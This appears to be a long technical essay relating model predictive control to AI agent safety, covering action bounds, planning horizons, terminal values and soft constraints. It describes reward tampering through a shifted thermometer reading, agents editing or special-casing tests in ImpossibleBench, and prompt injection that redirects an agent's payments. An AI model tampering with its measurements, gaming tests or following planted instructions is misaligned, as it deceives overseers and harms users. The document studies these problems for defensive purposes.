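Engineers can set a bound on an action only if they have thought of it and know how much of it is safe, but they can leave it out without doing either. If they build a controller that cannot send email, they don't have to work out how a persuasive message could harm a refinery. Leaving actions out therefore protects the plant against dangers that nobody has thought of, which a written rule cannot do. An industrial controller is harmless in large part because of the actions it lacks. For instance, it cannot resist being switched off if none of its actions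 affects the switch.

Adding a single action to the tank shows how much depends on this. Suppose the controller can also shift the thermometer's reading by +5 degrees, and the cost depends on the forecast reading. The tank is at 55 and the target is still 60:

| Plan | Tank | Reading | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat 3, 3, 2 | 57, 59, 60 | 57, 59, 60 | 9 + 1 + 0 = 10 |
| Shift the reading by +5, heat 1, 1, 1 | 55, 55, 55 | 60, 60, 60 | 0 |

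The optimizer shifts the reading to 60, but the tank stays at 55. The model correctly forecast the reading, and the heater stayed within its limits. As with the drifting thermometer, measuring again doesn't help.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) treats this as a general problem for AI agents scored by a formula that takes their observations as input. An agent tampers with that input when it changes how its observations relate to the things the task is about, for example by putting a picture in front of its camera.

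An engineer could fix the tank example by scoring the modeled temperature instead of the thermometer reading, so that shifting the reading would not improve the score. This requires a model with separate equations for the tank and the thermometer. A general predictor learns mostly from recorded readings and may not represent the temperature separately from the reading.

Bounding the shift reduces the problem but does not remove it. If the controller may shift the reading by at most 1 degree, its best plan is to shift it by the full degree and heat by 3, 3 and 1. The readings are 58, 60 and 60, the cost falls from 10 to 4, and the tank settles at 59. Limiting only how fast the shift can grow is worse. Suppose it can grow by 1 degree per step and the cost includes a small penalty for fuel use. Once the reading reaches 60, the lowest-cost plan is to turn the heater off and raise the shift by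 a degree every step, so the reading stays at 60 while the tank goes cold.

Programming agents can often edit the tests that measure their work. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) gives them tasks that they cannot solve honestly, so an agent that passes the tests must have cheated. Making the tests read-only stopped agents from editing them, which had been Opus 4.1's main way of cheating, but agents could still cheat in other ways, such as writing code that handles the tested cases specially. Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero, but the agents also did worse on the original, solvable tasks, because tests also help an honest programmer. A refinery's controller has no legitimate use for altering its thermometer, so removing that ability does not make it perform worse.

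### Text, code and messages as actions

In most current AI agents, a language model chooses the actions and ordinary software carries them out. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the common types of action: calls to predefined tools, programs the agent writes itself, requests to web services and databases, clicks and keystrokes, and free text for a person or another agent. It describes code as the most expressive type. Adding the single action "run a program" to an agent's list allows the agent to do anything a program can do on the machine.

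Bounds and rate limits need a measure of distance under which nearby actions have similar effects. A heater set to 2.1 does nearly the same thing as one set to 2. But "Do not release the funds" and "Do now release the funds" differ by one letter, while two polite refusals may have hardly a word in common. A rule that an agent may change only a few letters at a time would block harmless rewordings and allow the reversal. Clicks have the same problem, even though screen coordinates have a minimum and a maximum, as a controller's inputs do. A click that cancels a deletion may be only a few millimetres from one that confirms it.

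The effect of a message also depends on who reads it. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) divides an agent's actions into free text and actions on its environment, and describes text as something for people or machines to interpret, which does not directly change the outside world. This distinction is useful to programmers but is a poor guide to harm. A letter that starts a bank run does all its harm through its readers, and the same letter may calm one customer and alarm another. Unlike a heater's power rating, which limits what the heater can do to a tank of a given size, the contents of a letter don't limit what its readers will do. If the reader is another AI agent, it may treat the text as an instruction.

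An optimizer that writes messages also has far more actions to search. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) notes that by default a model may choose any token in its vocabulary at every step. Llama-3 has about 128,000 tokens, so there are more than 10^510 possible messages of 100 tokens. *ARIA* (2025), which trains agents for negotiation-like tasks, contrasts open-ended language with tasks where the agent picks from a predefined, checkable set. With open-ended language, training methods have to sample a vast space with no structure to guide them. A planner would have the same difficulty, because it could generate some candidate messages, forecast the result of each and send the best, but it could not evaluate all the others.

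This makes testing less informative. Suppose one candidate in 10,000 is harmful but gets the top score. A test of 1,000 candidates would miss it nine times out of ten. A system that generates 100 candidates per decision would generate and choose it about once in every 100 decisions. Generating fewer candidates would make this rarer but would also make the system worse at finding good plans.

### Attempts to bound open-ended actions

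The simplest remedy is to go back to a fixed list of actions. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to protect agents from prompt injection, an attack in which somebody plants instructions in text that the agent will read. The design closest to an industrial controller is the action-selector, in which the language model only translates a request into one of a few predefined actions. A customer-service agent, for example, might be limited to retrieving a link to the customer's last order or directing the customer to the settings for passwords or payment details, so a bad choice would give the customer the wrong link. The results of these actions don't go back to the model.

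An agent like this is less general, but it is again protected by the actions it cannot take. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think general-purpose agents built on current language models are unlikely to be able to offer reliable safety guarantees. They are concerned with attackers, but a short list of allowed actions also helps with the thermometer problem, which can occur without one.

*Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) proposes a less drastic version, in which an agent sees a high-risk tool only when the task requires it and someone has authorized its use. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) says that an agent typically has access to all its tools, whether or not the task needs them. It says this is hard to change because a language model can act as almost any program, so nobody can say in advance which permissions it will need, and because the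 person giving it a task may know nothing about security. A refinery controller's list, by contrast, can be kept short because an engineer knows in advance what the controller is for.

Another approach is to restrict the agent to typed tool calls, in which the model names a tool and supplies arguments of set types, such as an amount and an account number. Software can block any token that would break the format. It can also check the values, so a payment can have a maximum, just as a heater can. But many tool calls include free text. In an example from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, a user asks an assistant to email today's schedule to his boss. The assistant fixes its plan, including the recipient, before it opens the calendar, so text planted in the calendar cannot redirect the email, though it can still change what the email says.

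Even without free text, limiting which tools an agent can use may do little to limit its actions. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a banking task in which an agent reads a landlord's notice and raises the rent payment from 1,100 to 1,200. An attacker has added an instruction to the notice to redirect a different regular payment to the attacker's account. Both changes use the same tool with different arguments, so a rule that only names tools has to allow both or neither. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an audit of three frameworks for building agents, which found that all three controlled which tools an agent could see but none checked the arguments by default. The equivalent in model predictive control would be to list the inputs a controller can adjust without setting their minimum and maximum values.

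Developers can add such checks. In Progent, which the same paper describes, a language model drafts rules about tools and arguments, ordinary software applies them to every tool call, and any change that widens the agent's permissions needs approval. The software enforces these rules as strictly as a heater limit, but a language model still has to work out the limits from the task.

Spending limits come closer to a controller's bounds, because money is a number that a company can cap per payment and per day. The cap applies only to the agent's own spending, not to what other people spend because of something the agent wrote. Permissions have a similar gap when several agents work together. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) studies how permissions held by different agents in a company may combine. If one agent can read customer records and another can send email outside the company,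 neither can leak the records alone, but they can together if they exchange messages.

The remaining option is to have the agent take small steps and ask a person to approve them. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) describes a common compromise in which a search tool may read untrusted web pages freely, but sending email, changing a database or running code may require explicit approval or arguments from a trusted source. Approval works best when the reviewer can see each step's effect. In the tank with the creeping thermometer, an operator who relied on the reading to approve each one-degree shift would see 60 every time. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also warn that tired or overloaded reviewers may approve unsafe actions. The system also chooses the wording of its approval requests, so if approval leads to a better score, the optimizer will favour wording that gets approval.

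### Measuring what the limits leave open

Most of these agents choose an action directly instead of comparing forecasts, so tests on them show how well the limits are built, but not how well those limits would hold against an optimizer that searches for gaps.

A limit that exists only as an instruction to the model is weak. *Says Block, Still Acts* (2026) put three open-weight language models in a simulated workspace and had them either judge a proposed action or choose the next one. In the main test, the action was technically possible but against the stated policy. Models that judged an action to be blocked could still choose it. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) studies agents that pick a more powerful tool than their task needs, and tries to correct this with security instructions and extra training, but both remedies leave the powerful tool available to the agent.

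Sharma and colleagues tested defenses that restrict an agent's tool calls. For each of 97 harmless tasks from AgentDojo, an existing security benchmark, they generated tool calls that the task did not need. They then checked whether each of five defenses would allow those calls at each point in the task. This reveals gaps that an ordinary test misses, because if the agent never attempts a theft, an ordinary test can't show that the defense would have allowed it.

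Each unneeded call has a weight that reflects the harm it could do. A reversible read or draft counts 1, a reversible action that affects someone else counts 3, an irreversible action that affects only the user counts 9, and an irreversible action that affects someone else or moves money counts 27. The score, called over-privilege leakage, is

```
leakage = total weight of unneeded calls allowed
          ÷ total weight of unneeded calls offered
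```

Suppose a test offers two unneeded reads, with a combined weight of 2, and one unneeded payment, with a weight of 27. A defense that allows only the reads has a leakage of 2/29, or 7 percent. One that allows only the payment has a leakage of 27/29, or 93 percent. The researchers chose the weights by judgement, and different weights would change the scores.

The five defenses, which included the Auto mode of the programming agent Claude Code, allowed agents very different amounts of privilege. Tight limits did not always make an agent less useful. Two defenses had leakage scores within 0.009 of each other, but agents completed 37 percentage points more of the tasks under the slightly tighter one. Another defense achieved part of its low score by blocking calls that agents were entitled to make for their tasks. The scores also changed with the language model that made the decisions, and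 even when the researchers repeated the same questions, whereas a heater with a maximum of 3 rejects a setting of 4 every time.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that developers have to restrict an agent at five levels: which tools it can see, whether the current step needs the tool, what arguments it may supply, how much data the tool returns, and how much authority it can pass to other agents. The paper says the field has no agreed criteria for evaluating these restrictions, and that a fair test would count wrongly refused actions, delay and the burden on users as well as the attacks prevented.

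These levels are hardest to apply to agents that operate a computer or phone through its screen. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* notes that fine-grained permissions depend on tools with well-defined meanings, which such agents often lack. Their actions may include little more than clicking, typing and scrolling, but with those they can do almost anything the logged-in user can.

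## Choosing how far ahead to plan

The heated tank's controller forecasts three steps ahead, so nothing that happens on the fourth step affects its choice. If a forecast stops too early, the plan that looks best can lead to disaster just beyond the horizon. Control theorists deal with this by adding a term to the cost function that represents everything after the horizon. With the right term, a controller that looks one step ahead can act exactly as if it had planned forever, so a short horizon may not be enough to make an AI system harmless.

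### Why forecasts stop

*Stability and Performance Guarantees for MPC Algorithms without Terminal Constraints* (Pannek and Worthmann, 2011) describes computing time as a typical bottleneck and attributes it mainly to the length of the horizon. The problem is worse when the controller must choose among separate actions instead of from a continuous range. With ten possible actions per step, there are 1,000 three-step plans and 10 billion ten-step plans.

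Forecasts also get less accurate the further ahead they reach. If the tank loses 1.5 degrees per step and the model predicts a loss of 1, the forecast is off by half a degree after one step and by 5 degrees after ten. In a plant whose deviations grow on their own, the error compounds. If the model predicts that a deviation will double at each step but it actually grows by a factor of 2.1, the true value is 5 percent above the forecast after one step and 63 percent above it after ten. Evers, Meo and colleagues note in *EfficientTDMPC* (2026) that errors compound in the same way when a planner uses learned models. The planner in *Temporal Difference Learning for Model Predictive Control* (2022) therefore starts training with a horizon of one step and lengthens it as the model improves.

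Typical horizons look roughly like this, though individual designs vary by a factor of two or more:

| Plant | Length of a step | Steps | Clock time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refinery unit | 1 minute | 60–120 | 1–2 hours |
| Heating of a building | 15–60 minutes | 24–96 | about a day |
| Car following a path | 0.05–0.1 seconds | 20–50 | 1–5 seconds |
| Legged robot | 0.03–0.05 seconds | 10–20 | 0.3–1 second |

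Engineers match the planning horizon to the speed of the system they control. Horizons differ by a factor of about 100,000 in clock time, but only by a factor of about ten in number of steps. A distillation column can take an hour or more to settle, a building's heating follows the daily cycle of weather and prices, and a walking robot has to plan its next footstep or two.

### A horizon that is too short

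Consider a plant whose deviation from its target, x, doubles at every step if the controller does nothing. It might be a reactor that gives off more heat as it warms. The input u adds to or subtracts from the deviation, so x(next) = 2x + u. Each step adds x² + 3u² to the total cost, and u can take any value.

With a horizon of one step, the controller minimizes x² + 3u². It cannot change the present x, so the cheapest input is zero, and the deviation doubles. Longer horizons give it a reason to act:

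```
horizon 1:  minimize x² + 3u²                 u = 0        x(next) = 2x
horizon 2:  minimize x² + 3u² + (2x + u)²     u = −x/2     x(next) = 1.5x
horizon 3:  minimize x² + 3u² + 4(2x + u)²    u = −8x/7    x(next) = 0.857x
```

The 4 in the last line is the cost of the best two-step plan from a deviation of 1. That plan costs 1 for the deviation, 0.75 for an input of −0.5, and 2.25 for the deviation of 1.5 that follows. The same reasoning works for any horizon. If the best plan from the next state onwards costs p times that state squared, then

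```
u = −2p·x / (3 + p)
x(next) = 6x / (3 + p)
cost of the whole plan = [ 1 + 12p / (3 + p) ] · x²
```

The number in square brackets is the p for a horizon one step longer. Starting from p = 0, it goes to 1, 4, 7.86 and 9.68, and settles at 5 + √28, or about 10.29. At that value, the controller multiplies the deviation by 0.451 at each step. The table shows what happens from a starting deviation of 1:

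| Horizon | Factor per step | Deviation after 4 steps | Total cost over all time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 16 | infinite |
| 2 | 1.5 | 5.06 | infinite |
| 3 | 0.857 | 0.54 | 18.5 |
| 4 | 0.553 | 0.09 | 10.5 |
| Infinite | 0.451 | 0.04 | 10.3 |

The first two controllers have a perfect model, find the best plan every time and measure again after every step, but the deviation still keeps growing. At a deviation of 1, the two-step controller finds a plan with a total penalty of 4. The first step incurs 1.75 of that, leaving a forecast penalty of 2.25. But the horizon then moves forward one step, and the best plan from the new deviation of 1.5 has a penalty of 9. Every new plan leaves most of the problem to a step beyond its horizon.

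This plant was unstable to begin with, and the controller did too little. A short horizon can also destabilize a plant that would have settled by itself. Rudolf Kalman warned in 1960 that engineers were wrong to assume that an optimal controller is always stable. One textbook example is a plant with two state variables whose output at first moves the wrong way when the input changes. Under a controller with a five-step horizon and a very small penalty on the input, deviations grow by 31 percent per step. With a seven-step horizon they shrink by 1 percent per step, and with an infinite horizon they shrink by a third. But a longer horizon doesn't always improve stability, according to *Analysis and design of model predictive control frameworks for dynamic operation* (2023).

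### A cost for everything after the horizon

A terminal cost is a term that charges the plan for the state in which it ends. For the doubling plant, the right charge is P times the final deviation squared, with P = 5 + √28, because that is what the best infinite plan from there would cost. The one-step controller then minimizes

```
x² + 3u² + P·(2x + u)²,   which gives   u = −1.549x   and   x(next) = 0.451x
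```

This is the infinite-horizon result. The controller still forecasts only one step, but the number 10.29 summarizes everything it needs from later steps.

The number doesn't have to be exact. If the engineer uses W instead of P, the one-step controller multiplies the deviation by 6/(3 + W) at every step, so the deviation shrinks whenever W is above 3. Too large a W makes the controller act more forcefully than it should, but in this plant the total cost never exceeds 13. Too small a W is dangerous because the deviation can grow, as it does by half at every step when W = 1. A longer horizon makes the controller less sensitive to this mistake, and a two-step controller stabilizes the plant even with W = 1.

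If u must stay between −1 and 1, the controller cannot correct a deviation above 1, because even the strongest input leaves the next deviation larger than the last. The terminal cost of P times x² is far too low for such deviations. It is correct only where the rule u = −1.549x stays within the limits, which is for deviations between about −0.64 and 0.64. Designers can therefore require every plan to end inside that range, which they call a terminal set.

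The terminal cost and terminal set together give a proof of stability. Grüne (2013), in *Nominal Model Predictive Control*, sets it out and says that the survey by Mayne, Rawlings and colleagues (2000), *Constrained model predictive control*, was probably the first work to develop the conditions systematically. Write ℓ for the cost of one step and F for the terminal cost. From every state in the terminal set, there must be an allowed input that keeps the next state in the set and satisfies

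```
F(next state) ≤ F(present state) − ℓ(this step)
```

In words, the terminal cost must fall by at least as much as the step costs. Now take the best plan at some moment and call its cost V. The controller carries out the first input and pays ℓ for that step. At the next moment, it could keep the rest of the old plan and add one more input at the end, using the input that the condition guarantees. This extended plan stays within the limits and ends in the terminal set, so the controller always has a valid plan (a property called recursive feasibility). It costs

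```
V − ℓ(first step) + [ ℓ(added step) + F(new end) − F(old end) ]   ≤   V − ℓ(first step)
```

because the condition makes the bracket zero or negative. The optimizer will return this plan or a better one. The optimal cost therefore falls at every step by at least the amount that the controller has just paid. Since V cannot fall below zero, the payments must shrink towards zero, and since only the target is free, the plant must approach the target. In the doubling plant with the right terminal cost, V starts at 10.29, the first step costs 8.19, and V is then 2.10. With the two-step horizon and no terminal cost, V rose from 4 to 9.

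Grüne's version assumes that the difference between the model and the plant is small enough to ignore, that the optimizer does at least as well as the extended plan, and that the cost is zero only at the target. Under those assumptions, a short horizon is safe because the terminal cost accounts for what happens after it.

### Doing without the terminal cost

Most industrial controllers don't use terminal costs or sets. *Analysis and design of model predictive control frameworks for dynamic operation* points out that MPC came out of the process industry without any theoretical guarantee. The refineries' record is therefore not evidence for the theorem. Refinery engineers usually choose a horizon long enough for the plant to settle, and most of their units do settle if left undisturbed.

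Terminal sets generally reduce the range of states from which the controller can start, which is partly why *Model Predictive Control for Constrained Linear Positive Systems on Graphs* (2026) omits them. In the doubling plant with limited inputs, the input is strong enough to correct any deviation below 1. But a controller that must end within 0.64 of the target can start at most 0.82 away with a one-step horizon, 0.91 with two steps and 0.955 with three.

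Grüne explains how to prove stability without terminal conditions. Instead of requiring the optimal cost to fall by the whole cost of each step, it is enough if it falls by some fraction α of that cost:

```
V(next state) ≤ V(present state) − α·ℓ(this step),   with α > 0
```

If the costs of the best plans stay within certain bounds as the horizon grows, α approaches 1, so any long enough horizon guarantees stability. The controller's total cost over all time is then at most the best possible cost divided by α. For the doubling plant, α is negative with horizons of one and two steps, 0.42 with three and 0.92 with four. With three steps, the total cost is 18.5, below the bound of 24.3.

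Here α comes from the exact solution, which engineers rarely have. Grüne gives a formula for estimating α using only bounds on the cost. For the doubling plant, the formula guarantees stability only for horizons of 22 steps or more, although three steps are enough.

Perez, Sanchez and colleagues (2026) look for a guarantee that doesn't require designing a terminal cost in advance in *On the recursive feasibility and stability of MPC without terminal constraints*. They add a tail of a few extra steps to the end of the plan and multiply the cost of those steps by a weight. If the tail is long enough and the weight is at least 1/α, the tail can replace the terminal cost. The doubling plant would need a three-step tail with a weight of at least 2.36. Raising the weight enlarges the set of starting states for which the guarantee holds. Like a terminal cost, the weighted tail is meant to make a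 limited plan account properly for what comes after it.

### Profit beyond the horizon

Economic MPC optimizes cost or profit instead of distance from a target. The proof above doesn't carry over directly, because the cheapest state may not be the one where engineers want to keep the plant. Planning only to the end of the horizon can also lose the plant money.

For example, suppose a battery that charges only from solar panels is full in the late afternoon. It holds one unit of energy, and the price per unit over the next five hours will be 20, 15, 10, 10 and 100. A controller with a three-hour horizon plans using only the first three prices. It assigns no value to energy left at the end of the plan, so it sells the unit immediately for 20. When it replans two hours later, its horizon includes the price of 100, but the battery is empty and can't recharge because the sun has set.

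A five-hour horizon would solve the problem, and so would a terminal value on stored energy. With a terminal value of 60 per unit, the controller keeps the energy until the fifth hour and sells it for 100. But the terminal value can't be too low or too high. At 5, the controller again sells for 20. At 150, it doesn't sell even when the price reaches 100, so the battery is useless, whereas an overestimate did little harm in the doubling plant.

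*Analysis and design of model predictive control frameworks for dynamic operation* lists a line of research, much of it by Grüne, on economic MPC without terminal conditions. The results typically concern plants with a single most profitable steady state. A good plan for such a plant brings it to that state, keeps it nearby for most of the horizon, and lets it leave only towards the end, for instance to sell off stock that counts for nothing once the horizon ends. Since the controller never carries out the end of a plan, it keeps postponing the sell-off. If the horizon is long enough, the average profit comes close to the best possible. With a short horizon, the sell-off can begin at the first step, as it did with the battery.

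### Terminal values that a planner learns

Nobody can solve an equation for the terminal cost of a humanoid robot, so AI researchers train a neural network, called a value function, to estimate it. The value function takes a state, and often an action, and estimates the total reward the system will collect from then on. These planners maximize reward instead of minimizing cost, but the value function serves the same purpose as P in the doubling plant.

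A well-known example is TD-MPC2, which Hansen, Su and Wang (2023), in *TD-MPC2*, tested on 104 simulated control tasks. It samples sequences of actions, forecasts each with a learned world model, shifts its sampling towards the better ones, and carries out the first action. It plans three steps ahead. Each sequence gets the score

```
r(0) + γ·r(1) + γ²·r(2) + γ³·Q
```

where r is the forecast reward at each step, Q is the learned value of the final state and action, and γ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. On one group of tasks, γ is 0.99. If the reward is 1 at every step for ever, the three planned steps contribute 2.97 to the score and the terminal value contributes 97.03. The planner looks three steps ahead, but 97 percent of the score comes from what happens afterwards.

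Hansen and colleagues say that without a terminal value, planning would be optimal only over the planning horizon and unlikely to solve the full problem. *Value Function-Guided MPPI for Hierarchical Planning and Control in Off-Road Autonomous Navigation* (2026) also describes value functions as a remedy for short-horizon planners' neglect of later consequences. Its planner uses a learned value at every point along the path as well as at the end. *Inference Time Policy Optimization for Offline RL with Differentiable World Models* (2026) adds a learned terminal value to forecasts from a diffusion model, the kind of network used to generate images.

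Training a value function doesn't require long forecasts. In the simplest method, temporal-difference learning, the software adjusts its estimate for one state towards the sum of the reward it then receives and its discounted estimate for the next state. Each update covers a single step, but over many updates the effect of a distant reward spreads back to the states that lead to it. A system can therefore learn to value outcomes hundreds of steps away even though neither its planner nor any single training example covers more than a few steps.

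The quality of the plan then depends heavily on the network. *TD-M(PC)²* (2025) argues that planning this way makes the system more dependent on accurate values, and reports that the values tend to be too high in tasks with many joints to control. Its method keeps the learned policy, which proposes actions to the planner, close to the planner's past actions. Later systems keep the terminal value and try to make it more reliable. Evers and colleagues stop each forecast at every depth up to the horizon, add the terminal value there, and average the results. This favours plans that look good throughout over plans that look good only at the last step. With this and several other changes, their system matched the final performance of BMPC, an earlier system, with 57 percent fewer training steps.

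Boyalakuntla, Liu and Boularias (2026), in *Beyond Policy Alignment*, use several value networks and lower the terminal value where the networks disagree. Together with two other changes, this raised the average return from 98 to 387 on a difficult balancing task and from 199 to 466 on a hurdles task, with large differences between training runs. On a running task, the average fell from 852 to 658. They caution that disagreement is only a proxy for error, so the penalty won't correct the error if all the networks overrate the same state. They also cite an experiment by Palenicek and colleagues in which looking further ahead during value training brought diminishing gains even with a perfect model, which is another reason to improve the value function instead of lengthening the horizon.

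### Short horizons as a safety measure

Gathering resources, winning people's trust and avoiding shutdown usually require a sacrifice now for a benefit later. Some AI safety researchers have therefore hoped that a "myopic" system, one that optimizes only over the near future, would have no reason to do these things.

The argument is sound if nothing in the score depends on what happens after the horizon. With a three-hour horizon and no value on leftover energy, the battery's controller will never save energy for a price more than three hours ahead. A general optimizer of the same kind would not work today toward a position that becomes useful only next year. This would rule out many of the long-term schemes that worry people most.

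A short horizon excludes only plans whose losses come more than one horizon before their gains. If a system can transfer money to itself within a minute, a one-minute horizon does not prevent the transfer. How much a system can do within a given horizon also depends on the setting. An hour is short for a distillation column, but a software agent can take thousands of actions in that time.

An optimizer also ignores harm that occurs after its planning horizon. The one-step controller let the reactor's deviation from its target double at every step because the consequences lay outside its forecast. Similarly, a myopic optimizer isn't penalized for a lie that people will discover next week, or for leaving too little money in an account to pay next month's wages. An industrial controller has the same problem, but its few bounded inputs limit the damage it can do.

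The hope that a short horizon will prevent accumulation also depends on designers leaving out the terminal value. They have good reason to include it, because without it the battery controller sells energy too early and the robot falls over. But the same term also gives the battery controller an incentive to accumulate energy. With a terminal value of 60, it stores energy whenever the price is below 60, and with 150 it stores all it can and never sells. A learned value function would give a general optimizer the same incentive to acquire money, access or influence if systems with more of these collected more reward in training.

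A score can also account for long-run effects without a separate term for them. Suppose a company has an AI system plan one day at a time, and a manager rates each day's work by how promising the project looks that evening. The rating is a forecast of later success, so it works as a terminal value, and a one-day optimizer will prefer actions whose benefits are years away. Leaving the value function out of the software wouldn't change this. To keep the horizon short, the score would have to depend only on what has happened by the end of the day, such as the number of invoices paid.

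A one-step controller with the right terminal cost makes exactly the same moves as one with an infinite horizon, so their behaviour doesn't show which is which. Anyone who wants to rely on a short horizon therefore has to examine everything that goes into the score. This is fairly easy in an industrial controller, where longer-term aims usually come from the site's economic optimizer as numerical targets that an operator can read. In the doubling plant, an engineer can check the terminal weight P by solving a quadratic equation. TD-MPC2 is harder to examine, because its value functions contain 3.2 million of the standard version's roughly 5.4 million parameters.

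## Writing safety requirements as constraints

Any term in a cost function can be outweighed by a larger one. If overheating a tank adds 5 to the total cost and the extra heat subtracts 6, the lowest-cost plan overheats the tank. Engineers who don't want the optimizer to make that trade can write the requirement as a constraint instead. But a controller can keep to a limit only if some available plan does so and its forecasts are good enough to find that plan. Refineries use constraints to operate close to their limits, which is profitable, and rely on separate equipment to prevent explosions.

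### Why output limits are usually soft

A controller can guarantee its heater setting but not the temperature, which also depends on the weather and on what people pour into the tank. Suppose the tank must stay at or below 62 degrees, and someone adds hot liquid that brings it to 64. Even with the heater off, the tank loses only 1 degree per step, so the next temperatures are 63, 62 and 61. Every plan therefore breaks the limit on the first step. If the limit is hard, meaning the optimizer must reject any plan that breaks it, the optimizer has no plan to return, and engineers call the problem infeasible.

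*Soft Constrained Model Predictive Control with Robust Stability Guarantees* (Zeilinger, Morari and Jones, 2014) distinguishes between limits that protect the plant and limits that only describe how engineers would like it to run. A plant can often tolerate a short violation of the second kind of limit. Among the products that Qin and Badgwell surveyed, only PFC, HIECON and NOVA-NLC offered hard output limits when planning control moves, and all but one product offered soft ones. Hard output limits can make a plant unstable if its output at first moves the wrong way, because the controller counters that early movement with larger and larger inputs.

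If the limit is soft, the optimizer can let the temperature reach 62 + σ degrees, but the slack σ is penalized. Starting from 64 degrees, the smallest possible slack is 1 on the first step and 0 after that, so the controller can find a plan again.

The shape of the penalty matters. Suppose the plant would earn most at 63 degrees, so the cost of one step is (y − 63)², and the limit is still 62. At a temperature of 62 + σ:

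```
squared penalty:  minimize (1 − σ)² + T·σ²    σ = 1/(1 + T)
linear penalty:   minimize (1 − σ)² + c·σ     σ = 1 − c/2,  or 0 if c ≥ 2
```

With a squared penalty of weight T = 9, the controller keeps the tank a tenth of a degree above the limit for as long as it operates. A larger T reduces the excess but never removes it, because the squared penalty for a very small violation is almost zero. With a linear penalty of at least 2 per degree, the controller stays within the limit whenever it can. Engineers call this an exact penalty, and Aspen Target uses one.

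An exact penalty works only if it exceeds the gain from breaking the limit. If the most profitable temperature rises to 70 and the penalty stays at 2 per degree, the best plan is to run the tank at 69. The penalty would have to be at least 16 per degree to hold the tank at 62. An engineer can calculate this for a tank and recalculate it when the target changes. For a general system whose gains could be a thousand dollars on one task and a billion on another, no fixed penalty is large enough for every case. The same difficulty would affect the guardrail objectives in LeCun's design if the system weighed them against its other goals.

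### When no plan meets every limit

Suppose one heater warms two tanks, each of which loses 1 degree per step. The product in tank A spoils below 58 degrees, and tank B has a maximum safe temperature of 62. Tank A is at 57 and tank B is at 62. Tank A needs at least 2 degrees of heat, but tank B can take no more than 1. If the controller applies equal squared penalties to violations of the two limits, it adds 1.5 degrees and breaks both by half a degree.

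Most engineers would rather lose the product in tank A than break tank B's limit. Qin and Badgwell likewise object that soft constraints spread violations over all the limits, including the most important ones. Some commercial controllers therefore let engineers rank the limits. PFC and HIECON drop low-ranked hard limits until they can find a plan that meets the rest. DMC-plus ranks the outputs when it calculates where the plant should settle. It optimizes the highest-ranked outputs first, then optimizes each lower rank without changing the results already fixed. With tank B ranked first, the controller adds 1 degree of heat, which keeps tank B at 62 but leaves tank A at 57, so the product in tank A spoils.

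Another remedy is to ignore the limits for the first few steps of the plan, as many as it takes for the problem to have a solution. Zeilinger and colleagues warn that this can lead to large violations that engineers cannot tune. The controller carries out only the first step of each plan, and this remedy removes the limits from that step.

A controller can also shut itself off when it can't find an acceptable plan. DMC-plus requires quantities such as the level in a tank, which keeps rising as long as more flows in than out, to settle by the end of the plan. If a large disturbance makes this impossible, DMC-plus shuts off with a warning. It also shuts off if its plan would end far from the intended steady state. This is acceptable in a refinery because the PID loops underneath keep running and the operators can take over. An AI agent that stops halfway through moving a company's records to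 a new system may leave them in a worse state than before, with no lower-level system to keep the company running.

Softening a limit guarantees that the optimizer will return a plan, but the plan may not work. With its input limited to 1, the doubling plant cannot recover from a deviation of 1.2, because even the strongest input lets the deviation grow to 1.4 and then 1.8. A hard terminal set would make this problem infeasible and so alert the operators. If the designers soften the terminal set, the controller returns a plan every time while the deviation grows. Zeilinger and colleagues explain that this kind of softening invalidates the usual proof of stability. Their method relaxes the limits on the state but requires every plan to end where the inputs can still bring the plant back.

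### Always being able to stop

A plan can meet every constraint when it is made and still leave the controller with no valid plan at the next step. *Implementation of soft-constrained MPC for Tracking using its semi-banded problem structure* (2024) notes that model errors and disturbances can cause this, and that linear models nearly always have errors. Even with a perfect model, it can happen if the planning horizon is too short.

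Suppose a car is travelling at 30 metres per second towards a wall 100 metres away, and its brakes can slow it by 5 metres per second every second. Stopping from a speed of v takes v²/10 metres, so the car needs 90 metres to stop. A controller with a one-second horizon and the single constraint "do not hit the wall" can keep the car at 30 metres per second, because the forecast ends with the car still 70 metres from the wall. But the car will then be too close to stop, and it will hit the wall whatever the controller does.

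The remedy is a terminal set, which here consists of every state from which the car can still stop:

```
distance to the wall at the end of the plan  ≥  v²/10
```

Keeping the same speed now breaks the constraint, because the car would end the second 70 metres from the wall and need 90 metres to stop. The controller has to brake with at least about two thirds of full force. With full braking, the car ends the second at 25 metres per second and 72.5 metres from the wall, and it needs 62.5 metres to stop.

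A valid plan always exists at the next step because the controller can brake fully. Each metre the car travels under full braking shortens both its stopping distance and its distance to the obstacle by a metre, so it can still stop in time. This property, called recursive feasibility, lets a controller with a one-second forecast avoid a crash several seconds away.

The guarantee depends on the number 10. On a wet road that halves the braking force, the car needs 180 metres to stop, so it was already too close to the wall when the example began. The guarantee also depends on a stopped car being safe. Engineers can usually name a safe state for a machine, such as a parked car or a furnace without fuel. Naming one is harder for a system that negotiates contracts or runs a company's payroll, where doing nothing can lead to a missed deadline or unpaid employees.

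### A margin for disturbances

Robust MPC keeps plans far enough inside the limits that disturbances up to a known size cannot push the plant across them. The tank's temperature limit is 62 degrees. Suppose an unpredictable disturbance can raise or lower the temperature by up to 0.5 degrees at every step.

If the controller never corrected its plan, the errors could add up. The temperature could be 0.5 degrees above the plan after one step, 1 degree after two and 1.5 after three. A ten-step plan would have to end at 57 or below to be safe, which rules out the target of 60.

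The controller can do much better if it corrects errors as they appear. Let e be the actual temperature minus the planned temperature, and let w be the next disturbance. If the controller adds the planned heat minus half of e, then

```
e(next) = e − 0.5·e + w = 0.5·e + w,   with w between −0.5 and 0.5
```

The error halves at every step before the next disturbance arrives:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 10 | Long run |
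|---|---|---|---|---|---|
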